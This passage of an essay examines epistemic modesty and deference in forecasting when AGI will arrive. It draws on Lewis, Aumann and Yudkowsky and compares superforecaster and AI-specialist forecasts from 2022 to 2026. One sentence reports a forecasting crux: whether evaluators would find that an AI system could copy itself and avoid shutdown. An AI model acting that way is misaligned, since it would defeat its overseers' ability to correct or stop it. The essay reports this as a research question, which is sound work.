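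Thomas Kelly gives more weight to the original evidence. If the leaves support a credence of 0.4, Beatrice has read them correctly and Adam has not, and Kelly doubts that she should move halfway towards Adam's credence merely because he made a mistake. In his later work, Kelly accepts that the disagreement is evidence too, but he still thinks both should end up nearer to 0.4 than to 0.8. This seems right as an account of what the total evidence supports, but it is less useful as advice, because Adam also believes he has read the leaves correctly.

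A theorem that Robert Aumann proved in 1976 doesn't apply to forecasters of AGI, though it seems to offer stronger support for modesty, because it requires people to start with the same prior and these forecasters don't. The theorem concerns two people who share a prior and update by Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising probabilities on new evidence. If their current probabilities for an event are common knowledge (each knows the other's, knows that the other knows this, and so on), the two probabilities must be equal. But two forecasters who began with Davidson's f at 1/100 and 1/1000 could agree on every piece of evidence and still disagree about the date.

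The theorem also doesn't imply that people should average their estimates. Lewis gives an example from the software developer Hal Finney, in which two coins land heads and two people each see a different one. Each reports a one-half chance that both coins are heads. Anyone who had seen tails would have reported zero, so both people can now be certain, whereas averaging would have left them at one-half.

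Something similar can happen with timelines. Suppose two forecasters both start at a 10 percent chance of AGI by some date, and each moves to 30 percent after reading a study. If they read different, independent studies, they should both move to about 62 percent after sharing their evidence. If they read the same study, they should stay at 30. The reported probabilities are the same either way, so the forecasters have to ask each other why they changed their minds.

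### Errors that go together

The wisdom of crowds depends on errors cancelling out, and they cancel less when people make the same mistakes. If each of n estimates has error variance σ² (the average squared error), and the errors of any two have correlation ρ, the error variance of their average is

σ² × (ρ + (1 − ρ)/n)

Averaging two estimates halves the variance if their errors are independent (ρ = 0), but reduces it by only 5 percent if the errors have a correlation of 0.9.

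| Estimates averaged | Variance left, independent errors | Variance left, correlation 0.5 | Variance left, correlation 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 75% | 95% |
| 10 | 10% | 55% | 91% |
| 100 | 1% | 50.5% | 90.1% |

Suppose a typical forecaster misses the date of AGI by ten years. If a hundred such forecasters make independent errors, their average will typically be off by one year. If their errors have a correlation of 0.9, it will typically be off by nine and a half. Averaging is still slightly better than picking one forecaster at random, so correlated errors don't give anyone a reason to trust her own forecast over her peers'. But when errors are this correlated, agreement among a hundred forecasters can be little better evidence than the opinion of one.

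Correlated errors cause more problems for the rule that your own view should count for no more than one peer's. Suppose the errors of those hundred forecasters have a correlation of 0.9 because they all rely on the same few papers, while another, equally reliable forecaster has worked separately and makes unrelated errors. The weights that minimise the expected squared error are 47 percent for her and 53 percent for the other hundred together. Weighting everyone equally would give her 1 percent. Even if her typical error were twice theirs, she should get 18 percent.

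Oliver would use these weights too, so the calculation doesn't refute modesty in the broad sense. Lewis himself discounts the popularity of belief in God because people don't come to it independently. But the right weights depend on how the hundred reached their views, and someone who sees only their dates can't tell how they did.

### When Yudkowsky expects a field to be right

Yudkowsky agrees that people should sometimes defer completely, and his book is about how to tell when. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which he co-founded, quotes the book's preface in *Announcing “Inadequate Equilibria”*. In the preface, Yudkowsky starts with efficient markets, where even a smart person should generally doubt that she can spot a mispriced asset. He then asks where else people should expect that kind of efficiency.

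Yudkowsky (2017) says in *Inadequacy and Modesty* that neither he nor his readers can predict a 5 percent move in Microsoft's share price over the next two months. Investment firms pay clever people very well to find pricing errors, and those people learn quickly whether they were right. Anyone who spots an error can make a fortune by trading on it, which also corrects the price. If Yudkowsky thought he had found an error in Microsoft's share price, he would sooner doubt himself than the market.

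Yudkowsky's contrasting case is the Bank of Japan, which he believed was creating too little money and costing the country trillions of dollars. Its governors received no bonus if the economy grew, and no outsider could correct the policy or profit from knowing it was bad. He was therefore not surprised that the bank might be wrong, and he believed economics bloggers whose earlier predictions had been good and whose arguments made sense to him. Soon afterwards, a new governor began printing money on a huge scale, and the economy grew by 2.3 percent after a period of decline.

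Yudkowsky's Bank of Japan example is weaker than he needs. He acknowledges that Nobel laureates had also criticised the bank, so a modest person could have reached the same view by siding with economists who had good records, as a commenter on *Inadequacy and Modesty* points out. Another commenter doubts that the bank's policy was so bad, since output per working-age adult had grown by 1.4 percent a year in Japan's slump, against 2.0 percent in the United States, and unemployment never rose above 5.6 percent.

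Yudkowsky's other main case is his wife's severe winter depression. The small lamps that doctors recommend had not helped, although time in the Chilean sun had. He found no published study of much brighter indoor light, but he didn't conclude that the idea must be bad. He spent about $600 on 130 bulbs, and her symptoms mostly went away that winter. One patient can't show that the treatment works, and he would be moderately surprised if it worked reliably. The case does show why it can make sense to act without first settling who is wiser when a test is cheap and gives an answer within months, but nobody can test a date for AGI that way.

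Yudkowsky also warns against overusing his own method. Someone who reasons sloppily can always find a story about broken incentives, and a method that finds failure in every field can't identify the ones that have failed. *Living in an Inadequate World* gives the example of someone who dismisses what physicists know about the Higgs boson on the grounds that academia is broken.

### What a crank would also claim

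Yudkowsky gives reasons for thinking he can sometimes do better than experts, such as having studied how people go wrong and practised avoiding those mistakes. Advocates of epistemic modesty reply that any crank could say the same about his own methods.

Yudkowsky thinks this reply ignores evidence. It groups everyone who believes they reason unusually well and assigns each of them the group's average reliability, however much they differ. He applies the same rule to dreams. If a third of the moments when people think they are awake occur in dreams, the rule implies that you should now be one-third confident that you are asleep. But you have evidence that a dreamer lacks, and you can use it even though a dreamer might wrongly claim to have it.

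The argument succeeds against the crude rule, but it doesn't follow that people who disagree with experts may ignore how often such people are right. Suppose that one in a hundred people who reject an expert consensus is right, and that those who are right pass some test twenty times as often as those who are wrong. Passing the test would raise a person's chance of being right from 1 percent to about 17 percent. Feeling sure wouldn't raise it at all if the others feel equally sure.

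Lewis doesn't hold the crude rule either, because he allows that some people are better judges than others. He asks anyone who dismisses experts, "How are you better?" Showing that economists are biased doesn't help an amateur who has the same biases and knows less economics. An acceptable answer would need something like the test in the invented example.

In practice Yudkowsky also defers to particular people. He and a colleague, Anna Salamon, once spent months disagreeing about how to teach people to abandon failing projects. She understood his reasons but still thought his plan was a mistake. It failed, and since then he has hesitated to disagree with her once she has heard him out. A rule of deferring to whoever has the more impressive record would have favoured him, because he was the better-known teacher at the time. He and Lewis agree that evidence of good judgment should earn deference,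 but they differ over how often people can correctly tell that their own judgment is better than an expert's.

### Three conversations about theories

In one chapter of the book, Yudkowsky recounts three conversations to show how modesty affects people's thinking. He calls his account unfair and biased, and he disguises some details.

In the first case, Yudkowsky asked to see the code for certain AI experiments before he learned their results, to test whether he could predict them. A technically trained supporter of MIRI resisted. Yudkowsky suspects this person took "making a prediction" to be something people do instead of running an experiment. In the second case, a start-up founder was disappointed that users had rejected an early version of his product. Yudkowsky thought anyone who had worked out what those users were trying to do would have expected the rejection, since the early version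 wasn't the best tool for the job. But the founder had learned to distrust theories and to put a product in front of users as soon as possible.

The third conversation is closest to the dispute over AGI. Another founder expected his company to grow no larger than the average firm in a related industry. Yudkowsky pointed out that the founder's customers would use the product quite differently, and asked how many people would benefit from switching to it. This sounded like fantasy to the founder, and Yudkowsky concluded that the outside view had stopped him from thinking about why anyone would buy the product.

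These are anecdotes from one side, and Yudkowsky doesn't report whether either company succeeded. Lewis also rejects the habit they describe. He wants people to build models and argue for them, because a community in which everyone deferred would never discover anything. But the habit would harm AGI forecasting. Someone who refuses to form a model can't say what she expects AI systems to do next year, so she can't find out early that she is wrong.

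### The outside view of a new author

Scott Alexander, in a review on Slate Star Codex, describes the book as, among other things, "a self-conscious defense of the author's own arrogance". This description fits the book's supplement, *Hero Licensing* (Yudkowsky, 2017), especially well. The supplement is an imaginary conversation set in 2010, when Yudkowsky was starting *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality*, a novel set in J. K. Rowling's world. A visitor from 2014 reports that the novel has become the most reviewed of more than 500,000 Harry Potter stories on the main fan-fiction site, with at least 15 million page views. The younger Yudkowsky says he would have given success on that scale a 10 percent chance. A critic called Pat Modesto thinks 0.1 percent is generous.

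Pat's estimate is an outside view. He assumes that 99 percent of the 500,000 stories are no competition, which leaves 5,000, and that Yudkowsky could get into the top tenth of these. That gives Yudkowsky a 1 in 500 chance of being the best, which Pat halves to 1 in 1,000 to allow for better writers on other sites. Yudkowsky replies that if this were right, there would be about a thousand stories as good as his. He had already read the most admired ones, and once he could judge the competition directly, its size was weak evidence of his chances.

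Pat then asks for the main things that have to go right and gives each a probability. Multiplying 80, 50, 25 and 50 percent gives 5 percent, before he has considered the audience. Yudkowsky objects that the conditions aren't independent (a writer who stays enthusiastic will probably also write faster) and that a project can succeed even if one of the conditions isn't met. He adds that a critic can make almost any outcome look unlikely by listing enough conditions. The same objections apply to low probabilities of AGI that come from multiplying guesses about a list of requirements.

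Yudkowsky got his own figure by imagining bets. He would have gladly bet on success at odds of 20 to 1 and would have been nervous betting against it at 4 to 1, so he settled on about 9 to 1, roughly the geometric mean. As evidence that such feelings are reliable, he mentions a test in which he gave ten ranges, each with 90 percent confidence, and nine contained the right answer. This is encouraging but weak evidence, because someone whose ranges contained the right answer only 70 percent of the time would do at least that well on about one test in seven.

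The novel succeeded. If two people had put its chances at 10 percent and 0.1 percent in 2010, its success would have been strong evidence for the higher figure. But Yudkowsky wrote most of the dialogue in 2014, when he knew the result, and he invented his opponent, Pat. He also chose a case in which Pat was wrong, though Pat would have been right about nearly all the other authors. Pat's reference class wasn't a good one either, since Yudkowsky was new to Harry Potter stories but had published other fiction.

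Yudkowsky suspects that arguments like Pat's are mostly about status. On his account, people feel that nobody should aim at a great achievement without already being important, and then they look for reasons why the attempt must fail. This may be true of some critics, but their low estimates can be accurate whatever their motives. Yudkowsky is also explaining away his opponents in much the same way that he objected to in 2010, when Hanson suggested that people take inside views to show off.

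The reviewer at the blog Bayesian Investor was not convinced by the book that modesty is harmful in general, but found the book useful for identifying areas where modesty does important harm. The reviewer expects overconfidence and underconfidence to do more damage in tasks unlike those humans evolved for, such as planning a company or writing a novel that sells a million copies. Forecasting AGI is presumably another such task.

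### Objections to strong modesty

Strong modesty seems to rule itself out. Lewis acknowledges that only a minority of epistemologists, and of his more intelligent friends, accept views like his, so a modest person should defer to the majority and become less modest. He answers that many of his opponents may only mean that people are entitled to stand firm, not that they will be more accurate if they do. He adds that other theories also run into trouble when applied to themselves, and he exempts modesty from its own rule. Elga defended the equal weight view in a similar way, arguing that a basic rule for forming beliefs can't coherently recommend its own rejection. The exemption is reasonable, but it means Lewis trusts his own argument over the majority on a difficult philosophical question, so he needs to explain why nobody else may do the same on other difficult questions.

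Another objection is that experts have often been badly wrong. Lewis accepts this but denies that an amateur would usually have done better. Drug companies, for example, design studies to favour their products, but favourable results are easier to get with a drug that works, so even their biased research tends towards the truth. If one group of experts is hopeless, another may still know more than the amateur. Lewis grants that a modest person will be slow to accept correct new ideas, but replies that she will also be slow to accept wrong ones, which are more numerous. If AGI arrives soon, someone who waits for the consensus to shift may have few years left to prepare.

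The most serious problem is choosing whom to defer to. For example, most people believe in God, most philosophers do not, and most philosophers of religion do. Yudkowsky once asked a defender of modesty why he didn't share the majority's belief, and he answered "just no". Lewis has a better answer. He discounts popular belief because people copy it from one another, and philosophers of religion because believers are more likely to enter that field. He ends up with about a 10 percent probability that God exists. These adjustments are sensible, but they all rely on his own reasoning about how other people form beliefs. He admits that the procedure starts to resemble an inside view and leaves room to fudge the result.

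He considers a compromise in which a person decides for herself which considerations matter and how they connect, but defers to experts on how much weight each deserves. His example is scientists who once doubted that space travel was possible. Astronomers and rocket engineers agreed on how much acceleration a spacecraft would need, but only the engineers were qualified to judge whether anyone could produce it. A person had to see that the question was about engines to know which experts to defer to.

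### Whose opinion on AGI dates

AGI timelines raise all these problems at once. Lewis gives the example of asking, in the early 1940s, whether anyone would soon build an explosive vastly more powerful than any before. Experts on explosives would mostly have said no, while the physicists working on the atomic bomb would have said yes. Several groups could similarly be considered experts on AGI timelines. Machine learning researchers know the systems best, but forecasting is not their job. Superforecasters, who have excellent records on other subjects and have been tested against AI specialists since 2022, know less about AI. People who work on timelines full-time know the arguments, but many of them took up the subject because they already thought AGI was important and perhaps near. Lewis discounts philosophers of religion because of this kind of selection.

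Elga's exception for politics may apply here. Two people whose timelines are thirty years apart usually also disagree about whether current methods will keep improving, how much benchmark results mean and what would count as AGI, so each can decline to treat the other as a peer. Christensen would forbid this because these are the matters in dispute. But if they set all of them aside, they can judge each other by little except general intelligence and past forecasts, few of which were about anything like AGI.

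Yudkowsky's test gives a clearer result, though only about the experts. Few people forecast AGI carefully, none of their dates has yet been confirmed, and forecasters who get a date wrong don't quickly suffer a loss that would correct the error. There is therefore little reason to expect their consensus to be as reliable as a share price. But the lack of feedback is equally a problem for anyone who disagrees with the experts, because that person can't show that they forecast better.

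People can build a track record on shorter-term questions about AI, and Yudkowsky's own is mixed. In *Inadequacy and Modesty* he mentions a careful friend (he calls him John) who won money from him by betting that AI would improve faster on certain measures than Yudkowsky expected. John also had a good record of spotting Yudkowsky's mistakes. By the standard Yudkowsky applies to Salamon, these are reasons for him to move towards John's view on the speed of AI progress.

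If no group stands out, Lewis advises having little confidence in any answer, which for AGI would mean a wide spread of dates. Christensen's restaurant bill example helps show what giving peers equal weight then involves. Suppose one forecaster expects current methods to produce AGI around 2032, and another expects them to stall and AGI to arrive around 2072. A third forecaster who regards both as equally reliable should give half her probability to each account, with one peak in the 2030s and another in the 2070s, rather than average the dates to 2052, which neither of them thinks likely.

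### Forecasters who read one another

Modesty also makes opinions harder to combine, because modest people publish estimates that already include other people's. If three forecasters each publish the plain average of their own impression and the dates they have read, the average of their forecasts quickly becomes distorted.

| Forecaster | Independent impression | Has read | Published date |
|---|---|---|---|
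| Ana | 2030 | nobody | 2030 |
| Beth | 2050 | Ana | 2040 |
| Cara | 2050 | Ana and Beth | 2040 |

The three impressions average 2043, but the published dates average 2037. Ana's impression gets two-thirds of the weight in the second average, Beth's two-ninths and Cara's one-ninth, only because Ana published first. The published dates are also closer together than the impressions, so a reader may think the result is more certain than it is.

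Published models of AI progress can share errors in the same way. Davidson's 2023 model extended Cotra's, and both projected too little growth in effective compute. Its median was only three years from Cotra's revised one, but this agreement is weaker evidence for either date than it would be if the models were independent.

Lewis recommends that people publish their impressions and mostly keep their all-things-considered beliefs for their own use. This helps, but it requires forecasters to know which part of their view is their own. Beth should report a changed impression if she finds Ana's argument convincing, but not if she changes her view only because Ana is clever. After several years in a small field where everyone reads the same essays, forecasters may find it hard to tell whether they were convinced or are deferring.

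Deference can also make individuals more accurate while slowing the group's progress toward the truth. A reader of Lewis's essay simulated a crowd guessing a cow's weight, with each member announcing a weighted average of her own observation and the average guess so far. Individual guesses were usually most accurate when members counted the crowd's average for about 78 percent of their guess, but the more they deferred, the more slowly the crowd approached the true weight. The simulation is unpublished, and the 78 percent figure depends on its assumptions. Deference slows the crowd because a person who repeats the average adds no new information to it.

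Keeping two numbers, a personal impression and a combined forecast, lets people divide the work. Lewis quotes the economist Scott Sumner, who argues for his own theory of monetary policy but says that if he were made dictator he should implement the consensus. In the same way, a researcher with an unusual model of AI progress can keep developing and defending it while a government preparing for AGI plans around the combined forecast. The government would still need her impression and her reasons for it to know how much she had added to that forecast.

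## Superforecasters and AI specialists as authorities on AI progress, 2022–2026

A forecaster who defers to others on AGI has to choose between people who know a lot about AI and people who are good at forecasting. Since 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute, which Philip Tetlock co-founded, has asked AI specialists and superforecasters the same questions. Superforecasters usually start from base rates, so many people treat their forecasts as the outside view on AI. But the superforecasters badly underestimated how fast AI would improve on benchmarks, the standard tests researchers use to compare systems.

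Critics of outside views often cite this result. It is good evidence that generalists underestimated progress on benchmarks, but weaker evidence that they are wrong about when AGI will arrive, and weaker still that AI specialists can predict the date better.

### The persuasion tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute ran its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament from June to October 2022 with 80 superforecasters and 89 experts, most of whom specialized in AI, nuclear war, pandemics or climate change. *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* explains that the two groups had different grounds for predicting the future, since the experts knew their subjects and the superforecasters had made accurate short-term forecasts.

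Participants first made forecasts alone. They then discussed them in teams of only experts or only superforecasters, moved to mixed teams, and finally read another team's arguments. The Institute rewarded both accurate forecasts and written reasons that made other people's forecasts more accurate, so nobody gained by keeping a good argument secret. Even so, *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that four months of discussion did not materially change either side's views.

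To get a date for AGI, the Institute asked when the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who wrote a well-known book on superintelligence, would affirm that AGI exists. This left the definition of AGI to him. The table gives the median answers.

| Who answered | AGI by 2030 | AGI by 2050 | AGI by 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters (27 to 32 people) | 1% | 20.5% | 74.8% |
| All experts (12 to 15 people) | 3% | 45.5% | 85% |
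| AI specialists (5 people) | 9% | 46% | 87% |

A straight line between these points reaches 50% at about 2077 for the superforecasters and 2055 for the AI specialists. But only five specialists answered, so replacing two or three of them could have changed the group's date. Participants also stopped updating their forecasts on 31 October 2022, a month before ChatGPT came out.

### Eight weeks of argument

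The two groups disagreed even more about the danger from AI. The median AI specialist in the tournament gave a 3 percent chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, while the median superforecaster gave 0.38 percent. Scott Alexander and other readers suspected that many participants were largely new to the arguments about AI and had not had time to absorb them.

The Institute tested this in April and May 2023 with an adversarial collaboration, a joint project between people who disagree. For *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues recruited 11 "skeptics", nine of them superforecasters, and 11 "concerned" participants who worked on AI safety or knew the subject well. The typical skeptic spent 80 hours on the project and the typical concerned participant 31. Every two weeks, each participant had a call with someone from the other side. Participants tried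 to summarise each other's views and find cruxes, meaning questions whose answers would change their minds.

The skeptics' median probability of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 (extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years) rose from 0.10 to 0.12 percent. The concerned group's fell from 25 to 20 percent, but three of the six people who lowered their forecasts did so because governments and the public had started to take AI risk seriously. Each side could summarise the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding probably wasn't the main reason they disagreed.

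They also found no crux that would soon settle the disagreement. One of the best was whether METR, which tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, or a similar group would find by 2030 that a system could copy itself and avoid being shut down. Learning the answer should shrink the gap between a typical pair of opponents from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5.

The skeptics tended to assume that the world changes slowly, and they distrusted theoretical arguments with many steps. The concerned group started from what happened to other large mammals when humans arrived, and doubted that base rates help much when nobody can say what the reference class is. This resembles the disagreement between taw and Yudkowsky in 2010, and paid participants with moderators couldn't resolve it either.

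A reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* thought the two sides argued in different styles because people who expect history to continue can point to the record, while people who expect a break have to explain why it will come. Another reader answered that long arguments about the future are still usually wrong, and that failing to persuade people with excellent forecasting records is a strong sign that an argument isn't good enough. The second reader has a point, but those records come mostly from geopolitical questions that resolved within two years. Rosenberg and colleagues acknowledge that nobody knows how much accuracy declines over many decades.

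The skeptics and the concerned group both thought AGI would probably arrive this century, and they disagreed mainly about what would happen next. The skeptics gave a 90 percent chance, and the concerned group 88 percent, that by 2100 AI would exceed human cognitive performance in more than 95 percent of economically relevant domains. Asked when AI would displace humans as the main force determining the future, the concerned group gave a median of 2045 and the skeptics 2450. A superforecaster's low estimate of AI risk is therefore weak evidence of when she expects AGI.

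One of the most informative questions for each group was whether its own peers would change their minds about AI risk by 2030. Rosenberg and colleagues think participants mostly expected their peers to respond to new information rather than conform. Agreement within a group is still weaker evidence if its members follow one another's opinions.

### Scoring the short-run questions

By 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute knew the answers to 38 of the tournament's 172 questions. Four of them concerned well-known tests of AI. Three were about MATH (problems from school mathematics competitions), MMLU (multiple-choice questions on 57 subjects) and QuALITY (questions about long passages of text). The fourth asked when an AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best school mathematicians. The Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong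 in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* gives the probabilities each group had assigned to the actual outcomes.

| Outcome | AI specialists | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score achieved on MATH | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score achieved on MMLU | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score achieved on QuALITY | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Olympiad gold by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

The four outcomes in the table surprised both groups, but they surprised the superforecasters more. How strongly this favours the specialists depends on whether the outcomes were independent. If they were, multiplying the probabilities in each column gives a joint probability of about 1 in 500 for the specialists and 1 in 32,000 for the superforecasters, which makes the outcomes about 65 times as likely on the specialists' forecasts. But all four resulted from rapid progress in language models, and anyone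 who failed to foresee that progress in 2022 would probably have missed every one. If the four results amount to a single test, they favour the specialists by only between 2 to 1 and 4 to 1.

Across all the resolved questions, which also covered weapons and climate technology, superforecasters and experts answering in their own fields were almost equally accurate. The most and least accurate groups in the tournament were 0.18 standard deviations apart, too little to rule out chance. Superforecasters did better than experts on climate technology, where everyone was too optimistic but the experts more so. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the median superforecaster had expected $4.50 and the median expert $3.50. Machines removed about 0.01 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year, while superforecasters had forecast 0.32 million and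 experts 0.60 million.

One possible explanation is that superforecasters discount predictions of rapid technological change in general. This habit helped their accuracy on carbon capture but hurt it on language models. It would make them about as accurate as specialists overall, which roughly matches the scores, but it would not help determine whether AGI is more like carbon capture or language models.

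Individual forecasters did not beat either of two mechanical rules, one that assumed nothing would change and one that extended the current trend. The Institute attributes this partly to the many questions about slow-moving quantities and about unlikely events, which did not happen. The median of all participants' forecasts was about one standard deviation more accurate than a typical individual, so someone who wanted to defer in 2022 would have done better to rely on the whole group than on one member. But even the median did not clearly beat trend extrapolation.

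Later forecasts of AI progress were also mostly too low. *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd 2026) compares recent results with forecasts from the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which the Institute started in 2025 and which includes Todd. In August 2025 Todd predicted that AI would solve 32 percent of FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026. That was more than most panellists expected, but AI had already solved 40 percent by the end of 2025 and reached 94 percent by September 2026. Superforecasters thought OpenAI and Anthropic would together be earning $90 billion a year by the end of 2026, but the companies passed $100 billion in July. Todd concludes that superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most, and that AI experts underestimated it less.

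Todd had argued publicly in 2025 that there was a significant chance of AGI by 2030, so he isn't a neutral judge, though he marks many of his own forecasts as too low. His comparison is also biased by its timing. A forecast for the end of 2026 that was too low can be proved wrong as soon as AI passes it, but one that was too high can't be proved wrong until the year is over. Scoring in October will therefore make underestimates look more common than scoring in January would.

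### From benchmarks to a date for AGI

In 2022 the median superforecaster expected AI to win its first Olympiad gold medal in 2035, and the median specialist expected it in 2030. It took about three years instead of thirteen or eight. By a crude calculation, if each group had overestimated the wait for AGI by the same proportion, the superforecasters' date would move from about 2077 to 2035 and the specialists' from about 2055 to 2034.

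There is little reason to accept the assumption behind this agreement, impressive as it looks. Mathematics has answers that a computer or an examiner can check, which makes it easier to train a system and to tell when it has succeeded. Much professional work has no such answers, so a forecaster could be far too pessimistic about mathematics contests and still judge that work correctly. Todd notes that he and most other forecasters expected no large effects on economic output or employment by now, and that there have been none. But those effects would probably come late even if AGI were near, so their absence is only modest evidence for a distant date.

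The superforecasters do seem to have changed their timelines. In April and May 2026, LEAP asked its panel of AI scientists, economists, policy researchers and others, along with a group of superforecasters, when most panellists would agree that AGI exists. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) sets a demanding definition of AGI. A system on sale must outperform a 90th-percentile professional, judged by 2025 performance, on at least 90 percent of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation. It must also cost no more than five times as much to run as equivalent human labour.

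Experts gave a median probability of 80 percent that the panel would agree on this before 2100. If it does, their median date is 2050, with a 25 percent chance by 2039 and a 75 percent chance by 2065. The superforecasters also gave 80 percent, with a median date of 2047.

News reports tend to give the 2050 date without its condition. Multiplying the experts' two medians (0.8 × 0.5) gives about a 40 percent chance of AGI by 2050, and the chance doesn't reach 50 percent until the late 2050s. This estimate is rough, because medians of separate answers don't combine exactly, but including the condition makes the date several years later.

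In 2022 the superforecasters' date for AGI was about two decades later than the specialists', and in 2026 it was three years earlier than the experts'. The Institute had changed both the question and the participants, so these gaps don't show how far either group changed its forecast. LEAP allows a cleaner comparison, because the same 264 experts and superforecasters rated AI's likely impact by 2040 in both 2025 and 2026. The superforecasters raised their average rating by 0.39 points on a ten-point scale, and the experts raised theirs by 0.20.

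The superforecasters also expected faster progress on software tasks than the experts did. METR measures the length of task, in human working time, that AI can complete with 80 percent success. The superforecasters expected this to reach eight hours by 2028, and the experts by 2030. Both groups forecast about three and a half hours by the end of 2026, up from an hour and a half when the survey opened. Before the survey closed, a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model had scored three hours and six minutes. People who cite superforecasters as the more cautious group on AI are relying on their views from 2022.

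LEAP's date is also a forecast of opinion, because it predicts when half the panel will agree that AGI has arrived. The panel could be slow to recognise AGI, or too quick. A similar question from the Institute asked what share of panellists would later pick each of three scenarios as the best match for 2030. The Institute first reported the answers as the probabilities of the scenarios, but a forecaster certain that progress would be slow might still have answered 60 percent for the slow scenario because she expected other panellists to disagree. After readers objected, the Institute corrected *Introducing LEAP* and the report behind it. The AGI question avoids this particular confusion because its threshold is fixed at half the panel.

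AGI forecasts on Metaculus, a website where anyone can enter predictions, have moved both earlier and later. In one question, users predict when someone will announce the first general AI system, which must, among other things, pass a long Turing test and assemble a model car from instructions. In 2020 users typically expected this in about fifty years. By the end of 2024 the typical forecast was about 2031, and in July 2026 the median was October 2032, so the expected wait had hardly shortened in a year and a half. According to *A visualization of changing AGI timelines* (2026), two AI Futures Project researchers known for the scenario AI 2027 moved their dates later during 2025 and then earlier in 2026.

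80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines*, a review of five groups of forecasters, finds that every group had moved its AGI forecasts earlier in the preceding years, but that none is especially reliable. Their agreement that AGI is closer than they had thought adds little evidence, since they were all reacting to the same few AI systems.

### How specialists' dates have moved

AI researchers might seem the obvious alternative to generalists. AI Impacts, a research group, has surveyed people who publish at the leading AI conferences several times since 2016. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) reports the first survey, which 352 researchers (21 percent of those invited) answered. It defines high-level machine intelligence as the point when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". Respondents estimated when this would happen and when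 every occupation would become fully automatable, meaning that machines could do it better and more cheaply, whether or not anyone used them.

| Year of survey | Even odds for every task | Even odds for every occupation |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2058 | about 2138 |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 |

Between 2022 and 2023, the forecast date for every task moved 13 years earlier and the date for every occupation moved 48 years earlier. Both had moved later from 2016 to 2022. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022), which gives the 2058 figure, describes another survey from 2019. When its organisers went back to people who had answered in 2016, the group's date had moved from 2062 to 2076. But the 2019 respondents overall expected many specific milestones sooner than researchers had in 2016.

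The gap between the two columns is more troubling for anyone who wants to defer to researchers. Occupations consist of tasks, so if machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people, they could presumably do every job, and the two dates should be about the same. In 2023 they were 69 years apart. This change of wording made far more difference than the choice between specialists and superforecasters did in the 2022 tournament. Perhaps researchers picture a list of separate tests when they read "task" and a whole working life when they read "occupation". Either way, most of them can't have derived their dates from a settled model of AI progress.

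Forecasts also depend on which specialists are asked. Gruetzemacher, Paradice and Lee (2019), in *Forecasting Transformative AI*, surveyed people at three AI conferences in 2018. Those at a conference on human-level AI gave earlier dates, with less uncertainty, than those at the two general ones. They presumably chose that conference partly because they thought the subject was timely, which is the selection problem Lewis raised about philosophers of religion. Across all three conferences, the median respondent thought that within five years AI could feasibly automate 40 percent of the tasks people are paid to do. That looks too high for 2023, though nobody has measured the percentage well.

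AI researchers have also predicted far slower progress than has occurred. In an AI Impacts survey from December 2024, the median forecast among more than 1,000 researchers was that AI would solve a famous open mathematics problem, such as one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, in about 2054. Todd reports that AI seems to have solved one of these in September 2026, though mathematicians have not yet formally validated the result and may need years to do so. If the solution holds up, the median forecast on this question, in a field close to the researchers' own, was about 28 years too late.

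The specialists' forecasts on the tournament's AI benchmarks were closer to the actual results than the generalists' were, so specialists deserve more weight on similar questions about the next year or two. Nobody has shown that this advantage carries over to forecasting AGI. Specialists' estimates of when AGI will arrive also differ by 69 years depending on how the question is worded, so their dates do not deserve much deference.

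### Dates that have already passed

People inside AI companies have tended to err in the other direction. The website *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (AI Forecast Ledger, 2026) tracks prominent predictions, and by September 2026 it had settled five and marked four as wrong. Elon Musk had expected AI to be smarter than any human by the end of 2025, Dario Amodei of Anthropic had expected it to write 90 percent of code by then, and Sam Altman of OpenAI had expected AI agents to join the workforce that year. The AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton said in 2016 that hospitals should stop training radiologists because deep learning would outperform them within five years.

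Five predictions chosen for being attention-grabbing can't establish a failure rate, and the site relies on language models to check its verdicts. It also marks Hinton wrong because the number of American radiologists rose by 17 percent between 2014 and 2023, although the sentence it quotes from him is about how well machines would read scans. A machine could match radiologists at reading scans and still not replace them, because they also do other work. That is a good reason not to infer AGI from benchmark scores, whether or not Hinton was wrong.

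Only Musk's prediction was close to a date for AGI. The others concerned narrower things, and under a yes-or-no verdict, a prediction that comes true a year late is as wrong as one that comes true fifty years late. Todd thinks company leaders were only slightly too optimistic. He estimates that someone who expected what they promised within six months to take six to eighteen months would have done well. If he is right, the leaders had a better recent record on the pace of AI than the superforecasters, even though they had an interest in sounding optimistic and the site marks all three of their settled predictions as wrong.

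The site's one success came from Yudkowsky, who disagreed with Christiano about whether an AI would win Olympiad gold by 2025. Yudkowsky had put the chance at at least 16 percent and Christiano at 8 percent, so the result favours Yudkowsky by about 2 to 1, though it would be misleading to say that he had predicted it.

In *How We're Predicting AI – or Failing To* (2012), Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala analysed a much larger collection of 95 dated predictions of human-level AI, the earliest from 1950. More than a third placed its arrival 15 to 25 years after the prediction was made. They found no clear difference between expert and non-expert predictions, or between predictions that had already failed and those whose dates had not yet passed.

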